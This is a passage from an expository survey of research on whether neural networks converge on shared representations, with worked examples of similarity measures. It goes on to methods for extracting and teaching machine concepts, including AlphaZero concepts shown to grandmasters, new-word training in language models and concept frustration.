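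If "good" were a natural latent across the moral judgments of different societies, someone could recover it from any one society's judgments alone. That may be possible for simple cases, such as needless cruelty, but it looks doubtful for those on which Alfour and davidad disagree. A language model could still learn very accurately what various people mean by "good" from their writing, even if the concept isn't natural. Whether the model acted on that concept would depend on its training.

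## Whether separately trained networks converge on the same representation

If the world largely determines which abstractions are useful, as Wentworth hypothesises, separately trained networks should organise their inputs in much the same way. Researchers test this by comparing which inputs each network represents similarly. They can't match features one to one, because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network often learn different features.

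### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, tasks and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and a network that learned enough from either would recover the same structure behind them.

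Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented photographs of places in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. They also compared vision models with language models, giving pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the similarities among its representations of the captions matched those among the vision models' representations of the pictures. But agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

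They suggested three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together. The similarity it learns for them then equals, apart from a constant,

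$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.04 / 0.01) = log 4, while two unrelated colours would get 0. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and descriptions, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

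Real captions don't fit the one-to-one assumption, since one caption fits many pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* points to this assumption and objects that the talk of a Platonic reality is unmotivated. The idea still had some success with colour. Huh and colleagues computed similarities between colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared these with the similarities that language models learn from text. Both gave roughly the layout of colours that people perceive.

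### Two ways to measure agreement

The figure of 0.16 is a neighbour overlap. To compute it, researchers find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input in model $A$ and in model $B$, count how many neighbours the two sets share, and average over all $n$ inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose a vision model places six things along a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 3, the van at 10, the ambulance at 11 and the taxi at 13. A language model uses the same positions but swaps the bat and the penguin.

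| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Bat | Penguin | No |
| Bat | Robin | Penguin | No |
| Penguin | Bat | Robin | No |
| Van | Ambulance | Ambulance | Yes |
| Ambulance | Van | Van | Yes |
| Taxi | Ambulance | Ambulance | Yes |

With $k = 1$, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. With $k = 2$, it is 1, because in both models each animal's two nearest neighbours are the other animals and each vehicle's are the other vehicles. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.2 and 0.4 here. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and $k = 10$, so a score of 0.16 means that the two models shared, on average, about 1.6 of each picture's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of a neighbour by chance.

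Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes account of every pair of inputs. Researchers subtract each model's average representation, make a table $K$ of the similarity of every pair, and measure how well the two tables match:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^A_{ij} K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

When each representation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions, which is 0.95 for the six items. The wide gap between animals and vehicles affects this score far more than the swapped bat and penguin do. If the language model placed the taxi at 100 instead of 13, every item would keep its nearest neighbour, but CKA would fall to 0.44. The two measures can therefore disagree in either direction, and much of the dispute in 2026 was about how to interpret such disagreements.

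### How model size inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without having more similar representations. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. When there are many dimensions and few inputs, chance similarities don't average out, so even unrelated representations get a positive CKA score. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two with 10 layers each have 100.

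To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took as a threshold $c$ the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a small model with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets an adjusted score of 0.17. A larger model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55 gets 0.11, so the adjusted score falls even though the raw score rises.

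Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the two models' representations matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, under which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

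### Larger test sets

Comparing nearest neighbours is a coarse test of whether two networks' representations match when there are few items to choose from. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other vehicle. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make of car.

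*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured how this overlap changes as the collection grows. With $k = 10$, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so a large collection doesn't force the score towards zero. With $k$ set to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language held steady as the collection grew. The six items show the same pattern on a small scale, since the networks agree perfectly about which things are vehicles but only partly about the single nearest neighbour.

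The link between ability and agreement also weakened. Among a million pairs with $k = 10$, stronger language models no longer agreed more with vision models. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with newer language models, agreement levelled off as the models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it kept rising somewhat with their scores on two simpler language tests.

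Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which might explain the gap. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100–250 words. With much longer captions, their agreement on how all the similarities rank was still 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

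### Shared relations without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs.

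For the six items, the vision model's tree links robin to bat, bat to penguin, penguin to van, van to ambulance and ambulance to taxi. The language model's tree shares three of these five links, so the score is 0.6. On the 204 real pairs, the calibrated tree scores were all above chance and generally rose with model size. Their correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

The researchers then also required the two models to agree on the length of each shared link. In a moderately strict version, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, about 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. In a version ten times stricter, about 6% of each remained. Some decline was inevitable because the weights can only lower the score, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge much more on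 which things are related, both locally and globally, than on distances.

### Criteria of different strength

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies conflict mainly because they apply criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on the order of those distances, and two that agree on the order must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. Having the same neighbours doesn't imply having the same spanning tree, or vice versa, so the criteria form a branching structure called a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion in the lattice, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest.

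This ordering holds for perfect agreement, but when agreement is imperfect, a high score on a strong criterion doesn't guarantee a high score on a weaker one. The six items, for example, have a CKA of 0.95 but share only half their nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether calibration itself could have removed the CKA trend. The score expected by chance is the same in every layer for neighbour overlap, but for CKA it is highest in the layers that spread their inputs over the most dimensions. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the threshold follows the highest chance level, even if the best match is in another layer. If that chance level rises faster than the score as models grow, calibration removes or reverses the trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. In the Pythia family,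 where the score rose faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed.

The calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families tested when the layer was fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. This is a serious objection to the claim that global convergence disappears, but it is weak evidence that global convergence exists, because two of the families had only three model sizes each, and in a third, preparing the representations differently changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00. Shi and colleagues say that the question of global convergence remains open, which seems right.

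Their objection to Koepke and colleagues is milder. With $k$ fixed, a larger collection tests finer distinctions, so at least part of the collapse comes from the change of scale. Koepke and colleagues largely agree, and treat the failure at finer scales as their finding. Shi and colleagues ran a test with up to 16,384 images. Overlap between vision and language models fell steeply, while overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly fell, which suggests that the mismatch between vision and language at fine scales is real.

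The spanning tree adds less evidence than it seemed to. A tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The same pattern appears in the six-item example, where both models' trees have one link between the animals and the vehicles, but it runs from the penguin to the van in one and from the bat to the van in the other. In real models, the remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

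### Comparison with human brains

Agreement between networks and brains would be harder to attribute to engineers' habits. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 models with functional MRI scans of people looking at photographs. These scans track changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. The 594 vision models received the photographs, and the 36 language models received a caption for each one.

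Models that performed better also matched the brain recordings better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. In the models that Shen and colleagues followed through training, the match with the brain improved before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards ability. This order doesn't establish that, because a network could learn general facts about its inputs early on that improve the match but aren't what later makes it capable.

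The scans came from four of the eight people in the dataset, chosen because their recordings were complete. The pattern of results was nearly identical in all four, so it probably doesn't depend on one unusual brain. But four people are too few to show how concepts vary between groups, and looking at photographs reveals little about concepts such as "promise" or "fair". The study also used CKA, so if the better language models tended to be wider, part of the 0.89 may come from width. A correlation with performance also doesn't mean that the match was close. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different vision models get comparable scores for matching the human visual cortex, so a good score is weak evidence about which of them works like a brain.

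### From agreement between networks to human concepts

Networks can agree with one another and still disagree with people. Most vision models group the fox with the starfish instead of with the cat, and a comparison among only those models would count this as convergence.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked whether the features that networks share are more human-like than the features they don't. For each of 162 vision models, they broke down the similarities among its representations of 22,248 photographs into 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for pictures of food. They then scored each dimension from about 0 to 1 by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, so no dimension was fully universal.

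People looked at the photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 of these dimensions and said what, if anything, the photographs had in common. They could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions reflected a kind of object or a meaning, sometimes along with a visual feature. Training models to match human similarity judgments also made their dimensions more widely shared in eight out of nine cases.

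This is the best evidence here for inferring human concepts from agreement between networks, but it supports only a modest version of that inference. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half, so even the shared half was closer to guessing than to the noise ceiling. The less shared dimensions accounted for as much of each model's similarities as the widely shared ones. If a feature recurs across many vision models, a person can probably recognise what it responds to, but the rest of the network may still be hard to interpret, and the feature may not cover the same cases as the human concept.

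### Shared world, shared data or shared design

Separately trained networks might converge because they learn about the same world, because people made or chose their data, or because engineers build them in similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis is that models converge on the statistics behind their observations, and argues that the stronger claim about reality needs more support.

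Network design seems to matter less than one might expect. Among 64 networks of four designs that learned the same labelling task, Mahner and colleagues found no reliable difference between designs in how universal the dimensions were. But all 64 were neural networks, so the comparison could not reveal a general tendency of neural networks to find certain solutions. The training objective can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues trained networks on images from one collection with one of two objectives, both of which reward giving related images similar representations. By a standard set in advance, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives differed in which images they placed near each other, even with 500,000 training images. A shared source of data therefore does not guarantee agreement.

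Human choices are hard to rule out as a cause of convergence among networks trained on photographs and captions. Seven networks trained on different collections from the web had similar universality scores, but every collection consisted of things people thought worth photographing and describing. A network trained only on faces scored about half as high as those trained on varied objects. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers often try to imitate human abilities, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

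Models of materials are a useful comparison because they learn about atoms without photographs or captions. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven separately trained models that all organised chemical elements in the same periodic way once researchers had translated their representations into a common space. This favours the explanation that networks converge because they model the same world, although people still chose which materials to include. The agreement also depends on the measure. Shi and colleagues cite a paper by Li and Walsh that found almost no overlap between the neighbours of single atoms in one such model's representation space and those in several others.

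A better experiment would change one factor at a time. Researchers could vary the data by training one network on photographs people took and another on recordings from cameras moving automatically around the same places. They could vary the world by using two simulations in which objects behave and occur together differently, and vary the design by including learners that aren't neural networks. If the shared world explains the agreement between networks, that agreement should fall sharply when the world changes and persist when the data or the design changes. The other explanations predict the sharpest fall when the data or the design changes.

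Researchers would need to test all the learners on the same inputs, including some that no person would have chosen, because a representation depends on the input as well as the model, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. They would also need to measure neighbour overlap at several scales and choose the layers in advance, or the result could again depend on the measure. Finally, they would need to ask people to judge how similar the same inputs are. If networks trained on the automatic recordings agreed with one another but not with people, the networks would have learned from the shared world to group inputs in ways that people don't, and some of those groupings might be concepts worth learning.

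## Finding and teaching machine concepts that people lack

Probes, like those that McGrath and colleagues trained on AlphaZero, can find only concepts that people already have. Studying a program's behaviour has much the same limit. Players who reviewed AlphaZero's games noticed that it tends to push the pawns near the edges of the board, but, as Schut and colleagues point out, this describes its play in terms that players already used.

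Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them for finding unknown concepts. But an autoencoder's dictionary doesn't mark which features are both useful and new to people. People naming the features may also give a new concept the name of the closest familiar one. A search for machine-only concepts therefore needs a way to pick out candidates without relying on a person to recognise them.

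### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero's choices

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) built such a search for AlphaZero and published the final version in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a program that searches through possible continuations. This program ends up with a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept often accounts for the difference between the preferred line and the rejected ones. For example, the preferred line might make White's pieces more active at every step.

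They record the network's representation of each position along both lines, writing $z_t^+$ for the position after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for its counterpart in the rejected line. They then look for the smallest set of weights $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

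$\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small tends to set most of the weights to zero, which fits the team's definition of a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge. The problem is convex, meaning that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, so a computer can solve it reliably.

Suppose a layer has three units and each line is two moves long. The formula, read literally, would accept a $v$ of all zeros, so this example requires the preferred line to score at least 1 higher in every comparison.

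| Position | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| After two moves | (1, 4, 3) | (2, 3, 2) | (−1, 1, 1) |

The first unit is higher on the preferred line after one move but lower after two, and the third unit does not differ between lines after one move. Only the second unit is higher both times, so the solution is $v = (0, 1, 0)$, found without anyone having to say what the second unit stands for.

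Real lines were longer. The team compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, which reduces the chance of finding a meaningless direction. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also ran a version with the inequality reversed, because a good plan may work by preventing something.

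Schut and colleagues first tested the optimisation on single positions with known labels. For concepts such as whether a given piece is on the board, about ten examples were often enough, and the inequalities held in 99% of new cases. For Stockfish's concepts, they held in 76%. Adding a concept's vector to the network's representation also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these vectors affected its play.

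### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most of the vectors this procedure produces are of no interest, because they represent something players already know or apply to only one position. To improve the odds of finding interesting ones, the team used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points higher than the other, disagreed about the best move. Choosing the right move in those positions probably depended on something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

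They then tested whether each candidate could be taught to another AI. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

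After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students had learned concepts as well as AlphaZero did in 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of what they learned was evidently general chess skill rather than the concepts themselves.

The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and as many from AlphaZero's games. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games took up 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. The team measured how well they could rebuild each concept vector from $k$ directions taken from either set. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and $k$ is 1. If the leading direction in the human games is (1, 0), the closest match is (0.6, 0), which leaves a squared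 error of 0.64. If the leading direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the error is 0.36. The novelty score is the human error minus the AlphaZero error, or 0.28 here. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

The novelty filter uses AlphaZero's representation of human games, not the players' thoughts, so a concept that people already know could still count as novel. Players might seldom reach positions that call for it, or they might consider it and decide against it.

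### A bishop move that seems to waste time

One surviving concept includes a position in which White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster who studied it wanted to move a bishop to the square e3, a natural move that develops the piece towards the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black can then chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

Black's pawn is now on h6, a small change that will matter once Black's king castles behind it. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for only a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the values beginners learn. White then goes on developing pieces rather than attacking immediately, yet stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

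Provoking a pawn to advance is an old trick, and players have sacrificed queens for centuries. Using a small provocation to prepare a sacrifice for long-term advantage may be new. In another position from the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later advances a pawn in front of its own king to open the game. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces while restricting the other side. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common.

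### Teaching four grandmasters

The team then tried the concepts on Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores are anonymous.

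| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the last player, but the gain it lists, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16.)

The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But they sometimes disagreed with AlphaZero's choices. In one drawn position AlphaZero forced the draw at once, and a player called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because a human opponent might still have made a mistake. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so matching its move isn't always good chess for a person. Schut and colleagues also noted that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the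 scores may understate what they had learned.

The gain from 25% to 46% is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the result far beyond chance. That standard error must be wrong, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain might still pass a conventional significance test, but a count of eight improvements against two declines would not, since a split at least that lopsided occurs by chance about 11% of the time.

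A bigger problem is that the team had no control for the human players, though they did compare their AI student with one trained on random AlphaZero positions. Studying a dozen surprising AlphaZero moves may simply prompt a grandmaster to look for surprising moves. The team raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. That seems fair, but the first player's score rose from 0 to 5, and it's hard to tell how much of that came from learning three concepts and how much from a better sense of what the puzzle-setter wanted.

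### A concept or a pattern of moves

The final puzzles were new and had different right moves, so the players can't have solved them by memorising moves. The grandmaster who missed the bishop move to g5 solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first and two of four afterwards. In one of those, the answer was a bishop move that forced a rook into a passive position before White began to play on the other side of the board. That puzzle resembles the earlier examples in style but has a different pattern of pieces.

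The player might have learned something broader than this concept, such as "consider a quiet move before the obvious one" or "don't worry so much about material", either of which would help on many of AlphaZero's puzzles. Researchers could check this with a crossover test, teaching one player concept A and another concept B, then testing both players on both concepts. If each player improved mainly on the concept they were taught, the teaching was specific, but if both improved equally on both concepts, they had learned AlphaZero's general style.

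The puzzles also never tested whether players knew when *not* to use an idea, because every position was a prototype. A player who had grasped the concept should be able to reject the provocative bishop move in a similar-looking position where it fails. In the same way, a feature labeled "dog" might be responding to leashes, and checking this requires testing it on a leash without a dog. The study had no later test, so we don't know whether the gains lasted beyond the experiment.

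One failure involved another concept, giving up material for space. A player found AlphaZero's pawn move in the first stage, but in the last stage rejected a similar pawn advance because Black seemed able to hold on to an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues think this concept may be inherently hard or need more examples. The failure also shows why they doubt that AlphaZero has wholly alien ideas. The program seems to differ mostly in which familiar considerations it gives weight to in a given position, and grandmasters have spent their lives learning different priorities.

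### Whether machine concepts need new words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples because they had no words for what they were teaching. Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper that this is a general problem and that people need to coin words for what machines know. They also want separate names for the machine's versions of human concepts. People already coin words when a useful idea becomes tedious to explain, as with "doomscrolling". Some ideas have a short name in one language but not in another. Dutch has *gezelligheid* for a kind of warm, sociable cosiness that English speakers need a phrase to approximate.

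The obvious reply is that the English speaker has just been given the phrase. People often describe new things with old words. A chess fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once, and anyone who knows how the pieces move can understand that definition without having heard the term before. If every machine concept can be described this way, people can understand AI with the vocabulary they already have.

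Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that a description may exist for any concept, but say it might be long and cumbersome, and that descriptions are hard to build on. English speakers can make "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", but without that word they would have to repeat its definition each time. This is a good argument for coining words for convenience. But the paper's title says that people *can't* understand AI using existing vocabulary, and the reply supports only the claim that doing so would be slow.

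A stronger version of their argument would start from the chess study. The description of AlphaZero's concept as exploiting weaknesses to improve piece placement is accurate, but like the remark that AlphaZero readily gives up material, it is too general to help anyone find the move. If anything helped the grandmasters, it was seeing examples. A new word for those examples would at least not mislead anyone into thinking they already knew the concept. But it wouldn't teach them the concept, and Hewitt and colleagues are clear that being able to refer to something is different from understanding it.

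### Adding one word to a language model

A language model keeps its word embeddings in a table, with one row for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds one new row to this table and trains only that row, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word.

They start the row off as a copy of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". Each training example is an ordinary question followed by a request such as "Give me a *w* answer", where *w* is the new word. It comes with a chosen answer $y_c$ that shows the concept and a rejected answer $y_r$ that doesn't. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $E_w$ is the new row, training solves

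$$\min_{E_w} \ \mathbb{E}\,\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

where the loss $L$ falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable, both on its own and relative to the rejected one. As in the chess method, a contrast between preferred and rejected examples defines the concept, and nobody has to define it in words.

The team taught seven concepts to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, using 2,100 examples for each. They then measured how far each new word moved the model's answers from its usual ones toward the training answers. For the "single sentence" concept, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word brought Gemma's average down to about 2 sentences, closing 98% of the gap.

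Then they asked the model what the word meant, though it had seen only answers that followed the word, never a description of it. Gemma defined a word trained on deliberately wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The team also asked the model twelve such questions and had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into a single instruction.

A model can easily invent a plausible meaning for a new word, so the team checked each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. If the description is good, it should change the model's answers in the same way the word does. They call this plug-in evaluation.

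| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Figures above 100% mean the answers showed the concept more strongly than the training examples did. On average, plain English descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, which is fairly good evidence for the objection that existing words are enough. But all seven concepts already had short English names, so the experiment can't show whether a model could describe a concept that has no such name.

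The same paper includes a concept closer to that. The team trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a quality that people can define but have little feel for. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, at 92% compared with 74% for the new word. New words may help most where people would struggle to say what they want.

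### Machine-only synonyms

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that when the team asked Gemma for synonyms of the word trained on single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". The team thought this was a mistake, but in plug-in evaluation, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it gave little more than a list of ingredients and the word "Repeat". The same instruction shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

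Such words look unrelated to people but affect the model similarly, and Hewitt and colleagues call them machine-only synonyms. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering but closed only 25% of the gap.

The name may be an overstatement. The researchers themselves judged that people wouldn't connect "lack" with brevity, but a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be left out. Gemma and Gemini are also both Google models, so similar training could explain the word's effect on both. Testing other companies' models would help settle that.

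Even so, the finding exposes a weakness in plug-in evaluation. The test shows that a description *causes* the right behaviour in the model, but not that a person who reads the description will understand that behaviour. "Lack" produces the behaviour fairly well but does not explain it to a reader. Someone who wanted to learn a machine's concept from its own description would also need to test human understanding, for example by having people read the description and predict the model's answers. The blog post adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

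### When known concepts stop fitting together

All of these methods require knowing where to look for new concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect that a concept is missing before anyone knows what it is.

Their simplest example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, a step towards one pole is a step away from the other. When the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink at once. The traveller has no concept of depth on a round Earth, so the two concepts no longer relate as the traveller expects.

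For each pair of concepts, the test uses only a sign, which is plus if they rise together and minus if one falls as the other rises.

| Pair | Relation |
|---|---|
| Distance to North Pole, distance to South Pole | − |
| Distance to North Pole, depth | − |
| Distance to South Pole, depth | − |

The minus sign in the first row is surprising because both distances fall as depth increases, so one would expect them to rise and fall together. Parisini and colleagues call a set of three "frustrated" when the product of its signs is negative, as it is here. They borrowed the term from physics, where it describes magnets whose interactions with their neighbours can't all be satisfied at once.

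In practice, the known concepts come from a concept bottleneck model, and candidates for the missing one come from a sparse autoencoder. The measure used to compare directions gives more weight to those that affect the prediction, especially when a classifier is undecided. In simulations of the traveller's problem, frustration by this measure was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, while ordinary similarity between directions did not distinguish the two. In other simulations, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate but left an unrestricted model's accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the missing concept, rather than a harder task, caused the drop.

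They also tried two real tasks. For spotting sarcastic headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of sentiment, which rises with both. For telling gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the known ones, though the reduction was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049 each time).

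The idea is appealing, but it has not yet been shown to lead anyone to an unknown concept. In both real tasks, the researchers chose the missing concept, and people already had it. The tests show that the measure responds when someone withholds a known concept, which is a sensible first step. Three negative signs can also occur without a gap in anyone's understanding. For example, the vote shares of three parties tend to be negatively related in every pair because one party's gain is the others' loss. Frustration is a hint about where to look, and someone still has to work out what the candidate direction means.

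### New concepts from scientific models

Scientists would gain more from machine concepts than chess players would, but *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers mostly judge scientific models by how well they predict. A model can predict extremely well without giving anyone a new idea. Recent work on Alzheimer's disease includes cases where a model gave researchers a new idea, cases where it only predicted well, and one in between.

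*FINGERS-7B* describes a model that combines genetic, metabolic and clinical data to detect the disease before symptoms appear. The model scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it identified patterns of gut bacteria that predict cognitive decline three to five years ahead. According to the Picower Institute at MIT, it also found new diagnostic markers and can estimate how a person is likely to respond to treatments. These results could be very useful to doctors, but the bacterial patterns offer only a prediction until someone can explain what the bacteria in them have in common or why they matter.

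*Unravelling Causal Genetic Biomarkers of Alzheimer's Disease via Neuron to Gene-token Backtracking*, by Li, Han and Lam, traces activity in a model's units back to the genes in its input. The resulting list of genes narrows the search for biologists, but it doesn't give them a new way of thinking about the disease.

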